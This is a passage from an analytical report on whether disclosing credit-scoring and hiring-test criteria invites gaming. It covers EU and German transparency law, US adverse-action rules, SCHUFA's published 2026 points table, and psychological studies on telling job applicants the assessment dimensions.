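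The court does not mention gaming in this part of the judgment either. Companies such as SCHUFA have cited both gaming and trade secrecy as reasons to withhold information, but the two reasons protect different information from different people. Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Every lender knows that credit utilisation matters, so that fact is not a trade secret, but a borrower who learns it may open a second card to lower their utilisation. The way a scoring company cleans its data could be worth a lot to a competitor but would be of almost no help to a borrower who wants a higher score.

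A company could raise gaming as part of a trade secret claim by arguing that its formula is valuable because applicants don't know how to game it. This might succeed in some cases, but the authority or court would still have to weigh the claim, and could ask for evidence that the proxies are weak, that applicants can change them and that they would benefit from doing so. A bare reference to manipulation, like the one in SCHUFA's 2018 statement, would not help the company much.

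The Court spoke of the "rights and freedoms of others" and named trade secrets and other people's data only as examples, so a lender might also argue that honest borrowers pay higher interest when others game the score. The Court neither accepted this argument nor ruled it out. The argument would be stronger with figures on how much more those borrowers pay.

A legislature can also restrict the right by law. Article 23 of the GDPR allows this for certain aims, including protecting other people's rights, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. A company cannot impose such a restriction on its own.

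### Laws that name manipulation

Some laws do name manipulation or fraud as a reason to withhold information. One is a 2019 EU law that requires online platforms to tell the businesses selling through them how the platforms rank search results. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover lending, hiring and education, among other areas, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Germany's tax code has a provision on the software that selects tax returns for closer checks.

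| Law | What it protects from manipulation | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Nothing specific | An authority or court weighs them case by case |
| EU platform-to-business regulation, Article 5(6) | Information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable manipulation of search results that deceives or harms consumers | A separate sentence leaves trade secret law unaffected |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Information that would compromise a business's ability to resist malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions | A separate exception |
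| German tax code, section 88(5) | Details of risk management systems, if publishing them could endanger equal and lawful taxation | Not mentioned there |

The platform regulation and the Californian rules treat manipulation and trade secrecy separately. The tax provision shows that gaming is a concern even where there are no competitors.

The exceptions would differ a lot in scope if they applied to a credit score. California's wording fits a job applicant who invents a former employer, but probably not a borrower who opens a second credit card, which is legal and involves no lie. The platform regulation covers manipulation more generally, but it requires "reasonable certainty", which is a demanding standard, and the harm has to fall on consumers. Platforms must also still disclose the main criteria for their rankings and why these count more than others. The German tax office's exception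 is the easiest to meet, because it requires only that publication "could" do damage.

The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions, not as a reason to leave them unexplained. The manipulation exception in the platform regulation is some evidence that EU legislators chose not to put one in the GDPR. The evidence is not very strong, because the platform regulation came three years later and Article 23 of the GDPR allows for exceptions in other laws.

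### Germany's section 37a

The SCHUFA judgment created a problem for scoring companies as well as a duty, because Article 22 generally prohibits a score that counts as an automated decision unless one of the narrow exceptions applies, as the law firm Heuking (2026) explains. Germany used the exception for decisions that a law authorises. A first draft of the provision reached the Bundestag in 2024. The final version, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, is part of the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) and takes effect on 20 November 2026.

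Section 37a permits two kinds of scores: those that predict a person's behaviour and are used to make decisions about a contract with her, and those by which credit agencies estimate her ability and willingness to pay. The first kind is broad and may include some hiring tests. Neither kind may use age, sex, name, address, payments into and out of bank accounts, data from social networks, or especially sensitive data such as health information. Companies must be able to show, by a scientifically recognised statistical method, that the data they do use are relevant to the prediction.

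People can ask the company that calculated their score for:

- their personal data and the criteria that went into it
- the relative weight of the categories and individual criteria that influence the score most
- how much the particular score can tell a lender
- the scores themselves and who received them

The company has to answer in clear and simple language, normally within a month. The Bundesgesetzblatt text contains no exception for trade secrets or gaming. It also allows consumer associations to seek injunctions to enforce section 37a.

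The weights matter most for gaming. Someone who knows their relative size can look for the cheapest way to raise her score, like the applicant who compared utilisation with years of history. The scoring company does not tell her where a particular lender sets its cutoff, so she may still spend money on changes that don't raise her score enough. The duty also covers only the most influential criteria, while vzbv has asked for the effect of every feature.

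Banning these data has a mixed effect on gaming. A score without social media data is harder to game, because applicants can easily manipulate their profiles. But applicants cannot realistically change their age or sex to get a loan, so a score without those features has to rely more on ones that applicants can change. There are still good reasons to ban the use of age and sex. The relevance requirement could also become important, since a company may have trouble justifying a feature that no longer predicts repayment because so many people have gamed it.

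Industry groups opposed parts of the law before it passed. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, objected in particular to the complete ban on address data and thought the draft failed to provide legal certainty. The credit agency CRIF's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) called an earlier draft partly contrary to EU law. Companies might now use the Austrian case to argue that if a member state cannot decide in advance that trade secrets always take priority, it cannot rule out protecting them in advance either. Germany could answer that section 37a requires disclosure of only the main weights and leaves the rest of the formula protected.

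### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds another right, to an explanation of individual decisions. It applies to people who face a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision affects them significantly and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The systems include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

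Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. It can therefore help a job candidate whom a recruiter rejected after looking at an AI ranking. The organisation that uses the system, such as the employer, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will remain the main source of that right for many credit scores. "Main elements" sounds closer to principal reasons than to a list of weights, and an applicant would probably learn less about how to game the score from them than from a counterfactual explanation.

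It is unclear when the right begins. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which formally already applies because the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so a company could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers to a list of uses that is already public. The company seems to have the better argument, because some systems on the list do not count as high-risk under the postponed rules.

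Under the same Official Journal text, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that keeps an unchanged ranking tool may therefore never owe rejected candidates an explanation under Article 86. If its recruiters really make the decisions themselves, it may not owe candidates one under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR either.

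## Credit scores: reasons for refusal and the published SCHUFA score

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, but the formulas behind the main US credit scores are still secret. SCHUFA, by contrast, published the complete points table for its new score in March 2026.

### What American lenders must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender normally has 30 days to do this. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that she missed its qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. If it used a scoring rule, the reasons must be factors that the rule scored.

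The official commentary on Regulation B also advises lenders that listing more than four reasons in these notices is unlikely to help, and it allows them to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also give her the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered it. If the number of recent enquiries about her credit was a key factor, the lender must include it even if that makes five. These factors can differ from the principal reasons for the refusal because they explain only the score. For example, a lender may refuse somebody with an excellent score because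 her income is too low.

Neither law makes an exception for complicated models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender breaks the law if it cannot give specific reasons because its algorithm is too opaque. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on its sample form if that isn't the real reason. Both circulars only interpret existing rules, so the duty to give specific reasons would remain even if the bureau withdrew them.

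FICO, the company behind the score that most American lenders use, tells the public somewhat more than the law requires. It publishes five groups of factors with approximate weights: payment history (35 percent), amounts owed (30), length of credit history (15), new credit (10) and the mix of credit types (10). These weights are for the general population and can differ from person to person. FICO withholds the formula, the exact features in each group, and how many points a given change is worth.

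### Renting a stranger's credit history

Even this much information supports a trade in good credit histories. An American cardholder can add other people to her account as authorised users, who may use the card but do not owe the debt. The account, with its full history, then usually appears on their credit reports. Parents do this for their children, and some companies sell the service to strangers, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer pays a fee, and the company finds someone with an old, spotless account who adds the buyer as an authorised user. The buyer does not need to see the card.

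Kenneth Brevoort, Robert Avery and Glenn Canner, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied piggybacking in *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2010), using a nationally representative sample of credit records. They concluded that it can raise scores materially, especially for people with few accounts or a short history, as one would expect, since a single old account changes the average of a thin file far more than that of a thick one. Piggybacking is a clear case of gaming, because the buyer has shown nothing about how she handles debt.

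Fair Isaac, as FICO was then called, announced in 2007 that its next score would ignore authorised-user accounts. In 2008 it told Congress that it would count them after all, mainly because of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders that consider credit history to include accounts that spouses share. This protects people, mostly women, whose only credit history is on a husband's or wife's card. Credit records did not reliably show which authorised users were spouses. Fair Isaac said it would instead reduce the benefit to people who had paid to be added to an account, but it has not published how.

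The feature that applicants could game also corrected an error for a much larger group. A lender that drops every feature open to gaming may end up with a less accurate score for people who never gamed it, and in this case may also break the law. Keeping the formula secret didn't protect the score, because buyers only needed to know that a long and clean record helps.

### Loan officers who try again

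Loan officers can also game a credit score. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, examines roughly 240,000 consumer loan applications at a large European bank. The bank's loan officers had no discretion over approvals. They entered facts about the applicant into a rating model, and the bank lent only if the resulting rating passed a cutoff. But the bank paid its officers according to how much they lent, and it let them change the entries and run the model again.

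Berg and colleagues compared how many times officers rated applications whose first rating fell just short of the cutoff with how many times they rated those that just passed. Applicants in the two groups should be nearly identical, so honest corrections to their data should be about equally common. Officers made considerably more attempts when the first one had just failed. After the bank moved the cutoff, the extra attempts occurred for applications that first fell just short of the new one.

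Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default, which should not have happened if all the changes had been honest corrections. Some may have been honest, since an officer has more reason to look for a forgotten source of income when the application is about to fail.

The officers needed no explanation of the model, because they could see after each attempt whether they had succeeded. They knew less than the Colombian officials who had the formula for the poverty score, but like those officials they controlled the data and had an interest in the result. A bank can deal with this type of gaming by limiting or logging the attempts, or by paying its staff differently, but not by keeping the formula from applicants.

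### Why SCHUFA gave up its secret

SCHUFA has changed both its reason for secrecy and its position on secrecy. In 2018 and 2022 it cited the risk of manipulation as the reason. Stiftung Kreditwirtschaft's *Zwischen Nutzen und Schutz* records a November 2023 talk at the University of Hohenheim in which SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, gave competition as the reason. The following year, SCHUFA used competition as an argument for openness. In its *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, a submission on an early draft of section 37a, SCHUFA welcomed the planned transparency duties, partly because they would keep rivals with less transparent methods out of the market.

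SCHUFA had meanwhile tried a partial solution, an online simulator, in 2022. According to BASIC thinking, it asked about seven of 17 possible factors and could show the effect of 1,800 combinations of answers, but the result was a simulation, not the user's own score. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, an account of a 2024 press briefing, Birkholz conceded that the simulator could not be completely satisfactory. SCHUFA then had more than 50 scores for different industries, transactions and individual customers, and each could weight a factor differently. A new credit card alone affected six factors, which also interacted. When consumers asked how another loan would affect their score, SCHUFA could only reply that it depended on the case.

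On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a single score for most purposes, based on twelve criteria. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, says the old method used about 250 data points, while Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number of criteria at around 100. SCHUFA attributes the change to new consumer habits, such as using small loans and comparison websites, and to people's wish for control over their data. Huertas notes that SCHUFA calls its new openness voluntary, but that commentators thought the EU judgments had made it practically unavoidable.

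None of this explains why publishing the formula would no longer help people manipulate their scores. SCHUFA now even lists "influenceability" as one of the new score's four principles, along with explainability, transparency and fairness. Whether the earlier secrecy was lawful is a separate question. According to n-tv's *Wie entsteht mein Schufa-Score?* (2026), Germany's Federal Court of Justice was examining in October 2026 how much SCHUFA had to tell people about its calculation.

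### Twelve criteria that anyone can add up

The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and is the sum of the published points for each of twelve criteria. SCHUFA describes most of the criteria in detail on its website, and *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve with their ranges. The table sorts them by the main way an applicant can gain points.

| Main way to gain points | Criterion | Points | What earns the maximum |
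|---|---|---|---|
| At once (93 points) | Mortgage | 0 or 55 | Having one, or guaranteeing one |
| | Identity check | 0 or 38 | A check that SCHUFA knows about |
| By waiting (562 points) | Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, last 12 months | 0–117 | None |
| | Enquiries from outside banking, last 12 months | 0–99 | None or one |
| | Age of current address | 0–94 | 20 years |
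| | Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 15 years |
| | Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 20 years |
| | Instalment loans taken out, last 12 months | 0–66 | None |
| | Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | More than two years, or no such line |
| By paying debts (344 points) | Payment defaults | 100–264 | None on record |
| | Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0–61 | Up to three years, or no such loan |
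| | Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | Repaid as agreed |

More than half of the points therefore depend mainly on time. Some criteria could go in another group. A loan's remaining term also shrinks if the borrower just keeps paying, and someone with a new revolving credit line might get the 36 points sooner by closing it.

Paying debts also doesn't earn all of the 344 points right away. While a default is open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists. Once the person pays, the criterion gives 100 points, its minimum, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA keeps the settled default on file for three years, after which the person gets the full 264. So 164 of these points come from waiting too, and 112 of them are added at once when the entry is deleted. Someone who knows this can put off an application until then, although lenders would learn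 less about her than if she had applied a month earlier.

The two criteria that people can change immediately are also less open to gaming than they look. Banks must check customers' identity when they sign a contract, and SCHUFA awards the 38 points as soon as someone reports the check. Most people with a bank account should already have passed one, so the points probably depend more on how complete SCHUFA's records are than on anyone's efforts. A mortgage is far too large a commitment to take on for 55 points, and SCHUFA says it counts mortgages partly because the bank's credit check is especially thorough.

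A guarantee is the new score's closest equivalent to an American authorised-user account, because it lets one person gain points from another's loan. But unlike an authorised user, who owes nothing, a guarantor has to pay if the borrower doesn't. SCHUFA says that current accounts somebody uses but does not hold do not affect the score, which rules out the simplest German version of piggybacking.

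### Trying to game the published points

Take an applicant who has never defaulted and has no loans or credit cards. Her only bank contract is a four-year-old current account with an overdraft. She moved house last month, and there has been one enquiry for a bank account in the past year. Her identity check is on file. She can calculate her score from the published points:

The score of 702 is the sum of the points for twelve criteria: 264 for no defaults, 23 for the bank contract, 24 for no credit card, 0 for a new address, 36 for no revolving credit, 82 for one account enquiry, 99 for no other enquiries, 66 for no new instalment loans, 61 for no remaining term, 9 for no instalment loan, 0 for no mortgage and 38 for the identity check.

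She considers getting a credit card because an old one can earn 81 points. She would first lose 24 points, because SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. The application would count as a second enquiry and take off another 38 points, unless she made it within 28 days of the first. With both deductions, her score would fall to 640. After a year the card would earn 23 points, one fewer than having no card. After five years it would earn 59, or 35 more than having no card, but a person who plans that far ahead to raise her score is probably not the kind of borrower that lenders worry about.

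Borrowers also can't raise their SCHUFA score by opening a second card to reduce the share of their credit limit in use, which worked with the made-up lender. None of SCHUFA's twelve criteria measures that share, and a new card lowers the score by 35 to 44 points unless the borrower has already lost all the points for enquiries or the 28-day rule applies.

But leaving that share out creates a different gap. A borrower whose only instalment loan has seven years to run gets no points for its remaining term or its status. If he repays it early, he gains 61 + 19 = 80 points, even if he borrows the money from a revolving credit line that he has had for more than two years and so owes as much as before. This would often be a bad deal, because revolving credit tends to cost more than an instalment loan, and he would need a large enough credit line. There is no evidence that anybody does it. Still,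 it shows that a rule that is mostly hard to game can have one part that is fairly easy to game, and that a published points table makes such parts easier to find.

SCHUFA advises people who want to raise their scores to pay bills on time, choose financial products they can keep for years, take one large loan instead of several small ones, and make any applications for a new account or card within a short period. Paying bills on time is an improvement, or at least good behaviour, but grouping applications together only changes how many enquiries the scoring rule counts.

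The last one arguably corrects an error, though. Under the old scores, searching for a credit card on a comparison website could trigger several enquiries and make a careful shopper look desperate for credit. SCHUFA says it has halved the weight of enquiries, from 40 percent in its score for banks to around 20 percent. This is consistent with the published points, since the two enquiry criteria make up 216 of the 999 points, or 22 percent. Counting a cluster of enquiries once should make the score more accurate for people who compare offers, but it also lets somebody who is desperate for credit apply to any number of banks within 28 days and have the enquiries counted once.

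Applicants can't fully control this criterion even if they know the rule. SCHUFA explains that when somebody buys on account or signs a phone contract, each company decides whether to enquire, and may do so because the customer is new or orders unusually often. Applicants could also try to use false data, for instance to keep the points for an old address after moving. SCHUFA seems to check at least some changes of this kind, which makes lying harder but also makes it harder to correct an error. According to vzbv, one consumer who wanted SCHUFA to correct the age of his address had to produce an official certificate of registration, for which he would have had to pay.

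### What the simpler score gave up

At the 2024 briefing, SCHUFA's head of decision strategies, Andre Muhle, described how the company gave up some accuracy to make its new score easier to explain. The previous scores dated from 2016 and used data from 2014. Newer data alone would have made the predictions significantly better, he said. SCHUFA then removed features that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, and as far as possible the interactions between features. It also preferred features for which the risk only rises or only falls as the value increases. These choices offset the gain from newer data, so the new score would predict defaults about as well as the old one.

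heise online reports no figures for either step. The account is plausible, and it's to SCHUFA's credit that Muhle mentioned the loss at all. But "as good as before" is a generous comparison, because the old score was ten years old when the new one replaced it. The cost of simplicity is the difference between the new score and the best one that SCHUFA could have built from the same recent data, and only SCHUFA knows how large that is. The final model may also differ from the one Muhle described, since SCHUFA had not yet settled it in 2024.

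Huertas reports that SCHUFA has since said tests by its corporate customers confirmed a high level of accuracy. But companies could try out the new score from April 2025, almost a year before consumers could see their points. A lender testing the score on records from that time can measure how much accuracy is lost by simplifying it, but not how much is lost by publishing it.

SCHUFA sorts its scores into classes such as "excellent" and "good". According to its own figures, 83 percent of people stayed in the same class when it introduced the new score, 9 percent moved to a better one and 8 percent to a worse one, most often from "excellent" to "good". If these shares apply to all 68 million people on file, more than five million of them dropped a class without having done anything. The figures are little help in judging predictive validity, because they only show how often the two scores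 agree. Where the scores disagree, it takes later repayment data to tell which was more accurate.

### People who stay with their bank

The points table may also stop people from doing things that are good for them. Someone who moves to a cheaper bank can lose points for the enquiry, and may lose more for account age if she closes her only old account. The law scholar Katrin Blasek asked in slides from 2025, before the new score came in, whether the criteria would hinder switching that is desirable in a market economy, and weighed this against their value for prediction.

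In June 2026 vzbv published an analysis of complaints that German consumer advice centres had received between March and May. It reports that consumers feel forced to consider their score when they decide whether to change provider or sign a contract. One man it quotes complains that he regularly compares offers and loses points for changing provider. Another person thinks that moving an account to avoid fees should not count against anyone. But neither says that they stayed with an expensive bank to avoid losing points.

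The federation chose particularly striking cases and notes that they do not show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The cases are good evidence that some people dislike the criteria, but only weak evidence that many have changed their behaviour. Some plausibly have, since SCHUFA itself advises consumers to keep financial products for the long term.

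Staying with an expensive bank to protect one's score counts as gaming, even if it hardly looks like cheating. If anything, the higher fees make the customer slightly less likely to repay. But this behaviour could make the score more or less valid. If careful people stop switching banks while people in financial trouble keep applying for credit because they need it, a high number of enquiries becomes a better sign of trouble. SCHUFA's customers would then get a more accurate score, at the expense of careful consumers who pay higher bank fees.

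Other complaints concern people who cannot reasonably gain points. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. SCHUFA no longer uses age, but a 22-year-old cannot have held a credit card for 15 years, and most people of that age have not lived at one address for 20 years. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people between 18 and 25 score "good" or "excellent". Another man had a score of 695 despite having more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts. The twelve criteria do not include income or savings, so his score did not reflect that he could have repaid almost any loan.

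Features that take years to change are hard to game, but they also respond slowly when somebody's circumstances improve. The new SCHUFA score reacts fairly quickly to some things, such as the end of a run of enquiries, but 244 of its points depend on how long a person has had the same address, card or bank contract.

### The scores that consumers don't see

SCHUFA did not publish everything it sells. According to Hesse, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed in September 2026 that other models exist alongside the new score, including one for mortgages. Some are more complex than the published score. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) calls them invisible and says consumer advocates are disappointed. Companies can also get additional credit data from SCHUFA on request. SCHUFA denies that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt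 neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

SCHUFA had already disclosed part of this at the 2024 briefing, when it exempted models for individual customers from its plan for a single score. In its submission on the draft law, SCHUFA said it had always delivered the individual data along with the score so that banks could weight the data as they saw fit. Many banks also look at an applicant's income and spending.

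The additional models make gaming the published score less useful, because a mortgage lender may be looking at a different one. They also make it harder to learn from SCHUFA's decision to publish. If the new score keeps predicting repayment well, the reason could be that published rules are safer than SCHUFA once claimed, or that the decisions with the most money at stake still depend on rules that nobody outside can see. An applicant who is refused despite a good published score is in the same position as OQ, unable to see the rules behind the refusal.

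### No results yet on gaming or defaults

As of early December 2026, no published data show whether people game the new score, or how well it has predicted defaults since consumers have been able to see the points. The complaints that vzbv collected come closest to evidence about behaviour, and they cover the first three months.

Good evidence would be surprising this early, because borrowers need time to default. People also have less to gain from raising the new score until more lenders use it. Only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new one by March, and SCHUFA expected half to have done so by the end of the year. The lack of reports of gaming is therefore only weak evidence that people aren't gaming the score.

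The slow changeover gives SCHUFA a good opportunity to test whether publishing the score leads to gaming. Both the old and the new scores will remain available until the end of 2028, so SCHUFA could calculate both for the same people and compare how well each predicts defaults. If the new, published score became less accurate from year to year and the old one did not, gaming would be a likely explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because the two scores share much of their data, so somebody who avoids enquiries to protect the new score also changes the old one. But SCHUFA already has the records it would need to check its earlier claim that publication would aid fraud.

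## Hiring tests: what happens when candidates know the criteria

SCHUFA will need years of repayment data to find out whether publishing its score made the score less accurate. Psychologists who study hiring can measure the effect of disclosure faster by telling some applicants what a test measures, leaving others to guess, and comparing how well each group's results predict performance. In *Transparency in Structured Interviews*, Klehe, König and colleagues (2008) did this with job interviews and found almost no loss of validity. In *Transparency of Assessment Centers*, Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues (2016) did it with job simulations and found a validity of 0.24 without disclosure and 0.08 with it.

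### Interviews and assessment centres

In a structured interview, all applicants answer the same questions, and interviewers rate the answers with a scoring guide. Each question targets a trait such as leadership or planning, which psychologists call a dimension. In one question, Klehe and colleagues asked applicants to imagine taking over a department whose employees had little confidence in them. Applicants got 5 points for seeking regular contact with the employees and encouraging them to talk about their work, 3 for helping those who asked, and 1 for doing nothing.

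An assessment centre is a set of job simulations, such as a group discussion or a presentation to a made-up customer. Observers rate the applicants on several dimensions in each exercise.

Employers who tell applicants the dimensions reveal much less than the whole scoring rule. An applicant learns that a question is about leadership, but not which answers earn 5 points or what total she needs. The made-up lender revealed about as much with its list of factors. According to surveys that Ingold and colleagues cite, 43 percent of assessment centres disclosed their dimensions in 2009, compared with 29 percent about a decade earlier. The earlier survey covered only the United States and the later one was international, so part of the increase may be due to the difference in countries surveyed.

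### What disclosure did to ratings and predictions

Most participants in both interview studies were recent or soon-to-be graduates who had signed up for interview training in Germany. They applied for a fictitious management trainee job at a car dealer. In the first study, 59 people got a handout that defined the four dimensions, and 64 got only general advice on job hunting. In the second, 159 people got a similar handout and also heard before each question which dimension it addressed, while 110 got no information about the dimensions.

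Telling applicants the criteria raised the average rating on every dimension in both studies. In the second study the gain was between a half and two thirds of a standard deviation, enough to lift an average applicant above about 70 percent of those who hadn't been told.

To test how well the interviews predicted performance, Klehe and colleagues put everyone in the second study through two group discussions and a scheduling task, without telling anyone the dimensions. The average correlation between interview ratings and ratings in these simulations was 0.24 without disclosure in the interview and 0.22 with it. People who knew the dimensions got better interview ratings, but those ratings predicted performance in the simulations about equally well, as one would expect if disclosure helped everyone by a similar amount. However, the simulations were a stand-in for a job, and they took place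 before the interviews, not months or years later.

Ingold and colleagues came closer to what employers want to know by asking real supervisors how well the participants did their jobs. The 194 participants had part-time jobs and would soon be looking for new ones. They spent a day in a simulated assessment centre with four exercises, and the best two each day won about $120 and $80. Before each exercise, one group saw the dimensions they would be rated on, with examples of good behaviour, such as giving vivid and concrete arguments to show persuasiveness.

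When candidates were not told the criteria, their overall assessment centre ratings correlated 0.24 with supervisors' ratings of their job performance. When they were told, the correlation was 0.08, which means that someone in the upper half at the assessment centre had only about a 53 percent chance of also being in the upper half at work.

The evidence for this drop is weaker than it looks. Ingold and colleagues compared the validities of the five dimensions with and without disclosure, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). But the scores on the five dimensions come from the same people and overlap a lot, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence. With about 88 people in each group, a gap this large between the two overall correlations would appear more than a quarter of the time even if disclosure made no difference. Which group people joined also depended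 on which dates suited them, although the groups were similar in age, intelligence and work experience.

The evidence on self-promotion is firmer. When asked afterwards how much they had emphasised their strengths and successes, the two groups reported doing so to about the same degree. People who promoted themselves more tended to be better employees in the group that didn't know the dimensions (a correlation of 0.24) but worse ones in the group that did (−0.20). The difference between these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance. Ingold and colleagues suggest that people who know the dimensions tailor what they say about themselves to the list, whereas people who don't know them promote themselves much as they would at work.

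Applicants did not seem to find the exercises fairer when the criteria were disclosed. When Ingold and colleagues asked whether the exercises had let applicants show what they could do, both groups gave nearly the same answer, 3.30 and 3.26 on a five-point scale.

### Measuring leadership and predicting performance

A test can get better at measuring leadership while getting worse at predicting who will do the job well. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity if it predicts an outcome such as job performance. An employer deciding which new hires need leadership training cares mostly about construct validity, while one who only wants to hire good workers cares mostly about predictive validity.

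Psychologists check construct validity by looking at which ratings correlate. Two leadership ratings should correlate even if one comes from a question about the past and the other from a question about a hypothetical situation. Ratings of leadership and planning should correlate less, even if they come from the same type of question.

Disclosing the criteria seems to help interviews measure the intended traits. In the second interview study, disclosure raised the average correlation between ratings of the same trait from different types of question from 0.24 to 0.29. The correlation between different traits within one type of question fell from 0.41 to 0.39. A statistical model with three separate traits fitted the data well only when participants knew which traits were being rated. Klehe and colleagues conclude that the disclosed interview had good construct validity. That seems generous,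 since ratings still depended more on the type of question than on the trait.

In the assessment centre, agreement on the same trait across exercises rose from 0.26 to 0.33. Kolk, Born and van der Flier (2003), in *The Transparent Assessment Centre*, also found an improvement among real job applicants, comparing 297 who knew the dimensions with 393 who did not. They found no improvement in a smaller study with students.

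The likely reason is that people who don't know the criteria sometimes misjudge what a question is meant to test. An applicant who thinks a question about a difficult team is meant to test planning will describe a schedule and get a low rating for leadership, even if she is a good leader.

### The ability to identify criteria

Kleinmann, Ingold and colleagues (2011), in *A Different Look at Why Selection Procedures Work*, argue that hiring tests predict performance partly because they pick up the "ability to identify criteria", the skill of working out what an evaluator is looking for. An applicant who misreads what a test is looking for may also misread what her boss wants. To measure this skill, psychologists ask people after each exercise what they think the observers were rating, and score from 0 to 3 how well each guess fits. People who guess better also do better in interviews, assessment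 centres and personality tests, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. Intelligence explains only part of this, because its correlation with guessing is 0.2 to 0.3.

Skill at guessing the criteria plausibly matters at work too, especially for managers, who rarely get an explicit list of what their bosses expect. In one study that Kleinmann and colleagues review, this skill had a correlation of 0.27 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, compared with 0.21 for the assessment centre's ratings. Once the researchers took guessing into account, the assessment centre's ratings no longer predicted performance to a statistically significant degree. If disclosing the criteria lets poor guessers catch up, the employer loses a useful signal that it never set out to measure.

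This differs from gaming that adds random noise to a score. By the earlier formula for uneven gaming, noise alone could cut validity from 0.24 to 0.08 only if its variance were eight times that of the original ratings, which is hardly possible on a five-point scale. If the drop was real, disclosure more likely removed a signal or helped worse employees more than better ones.

Kleinmann and colleagues also discuss two earlier experiments on disclosure. In 1997, Kleinmann used a second assessment centre as the outcome measure. In 2001, Smith-Jentsch and colleagues studied how directive people were in a flight simulation and how directive they said they were in the cockpit a year later.

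| Experiment | What the test had to predict | Validity without disclosure | Validity with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinmann, 1997 | Ratings in a second assessment centre | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Smith-Jentsch and colleagues, 2001 | Self-reported directiveness in the cockpit | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Klehe and colleagues, 2008 | Ratings in job simulations | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Ingold and colleagues, 2016 | Supervisors' ratings of job performance | 0.24 | 0.08 |

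All four validities are lower with disclosure, but a gap of 0.02 is too small to be evidence, although Kleinmann and colleagues count it in favour of their theory. The 1997 experiment was also a rather easy test for the theory, because the second assessment centre kept its criteria secret too, so good guessers had an advantage in both. The simulations in the interview study also kept their criteria secret, and the theory doesn't readily explain why disclosure made so little difference there. The rows are not directly comparable. The interview study's figures, for example, are averages over many single ratings, and the interview as a whole predicted the simulations considerably better than 0.24.

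### Who is good at guessing

Even applicants who aren't perceptive can learn the criteria. Kleinmann and colleagues list books, coaching programmes, discussion forums and other applicants among the sources of cues. The criteria are also easier to learn because employers tend to look for the same few things. The first interview study assessed planning, leadership, cooperation and information management, which are four of the five traits that structured interviews assess most often. An applicant whose friends or parents hire people for a living may know this before the interview.

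In 1987 the psychologist Paul Sackett asked whether people who run assessment centres would mind if he coached applicants for half an hour beforehand. As Kolk and colleagues recount, he argued that if such a short session can remove differences between applicants, they were never differences in true ability. That conclusion seems hasty if the employer only wants to predict performance. When two people know the answer to a riddle, the one who solved it alone may well be sharper than the one who heard it from a friend.

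Sackett's argument is stronger as a point about fairness. Supervisors' ratings can't settle that point, because supervisors may also favour people who know the unwritten rules. None of these experiments reports results by social background, so it is unclear how much of the ability to identify criteria is familiarity with how professionals talk. Kleinmann and colleagues also leave open whether people can learn this ability. If they can, keeping the criteria secret rewards applicants who paid for coaching, and the ability will become a weaker signal as more people pay.

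Secrecy also makes it harder to give a rejected applicant an honest explanation. An employer might tell her that she scored low on leadership when she had misunderstood what the question was about. That explanation might not meet the European court's requirement that companies explain what they actually did with a person's data.

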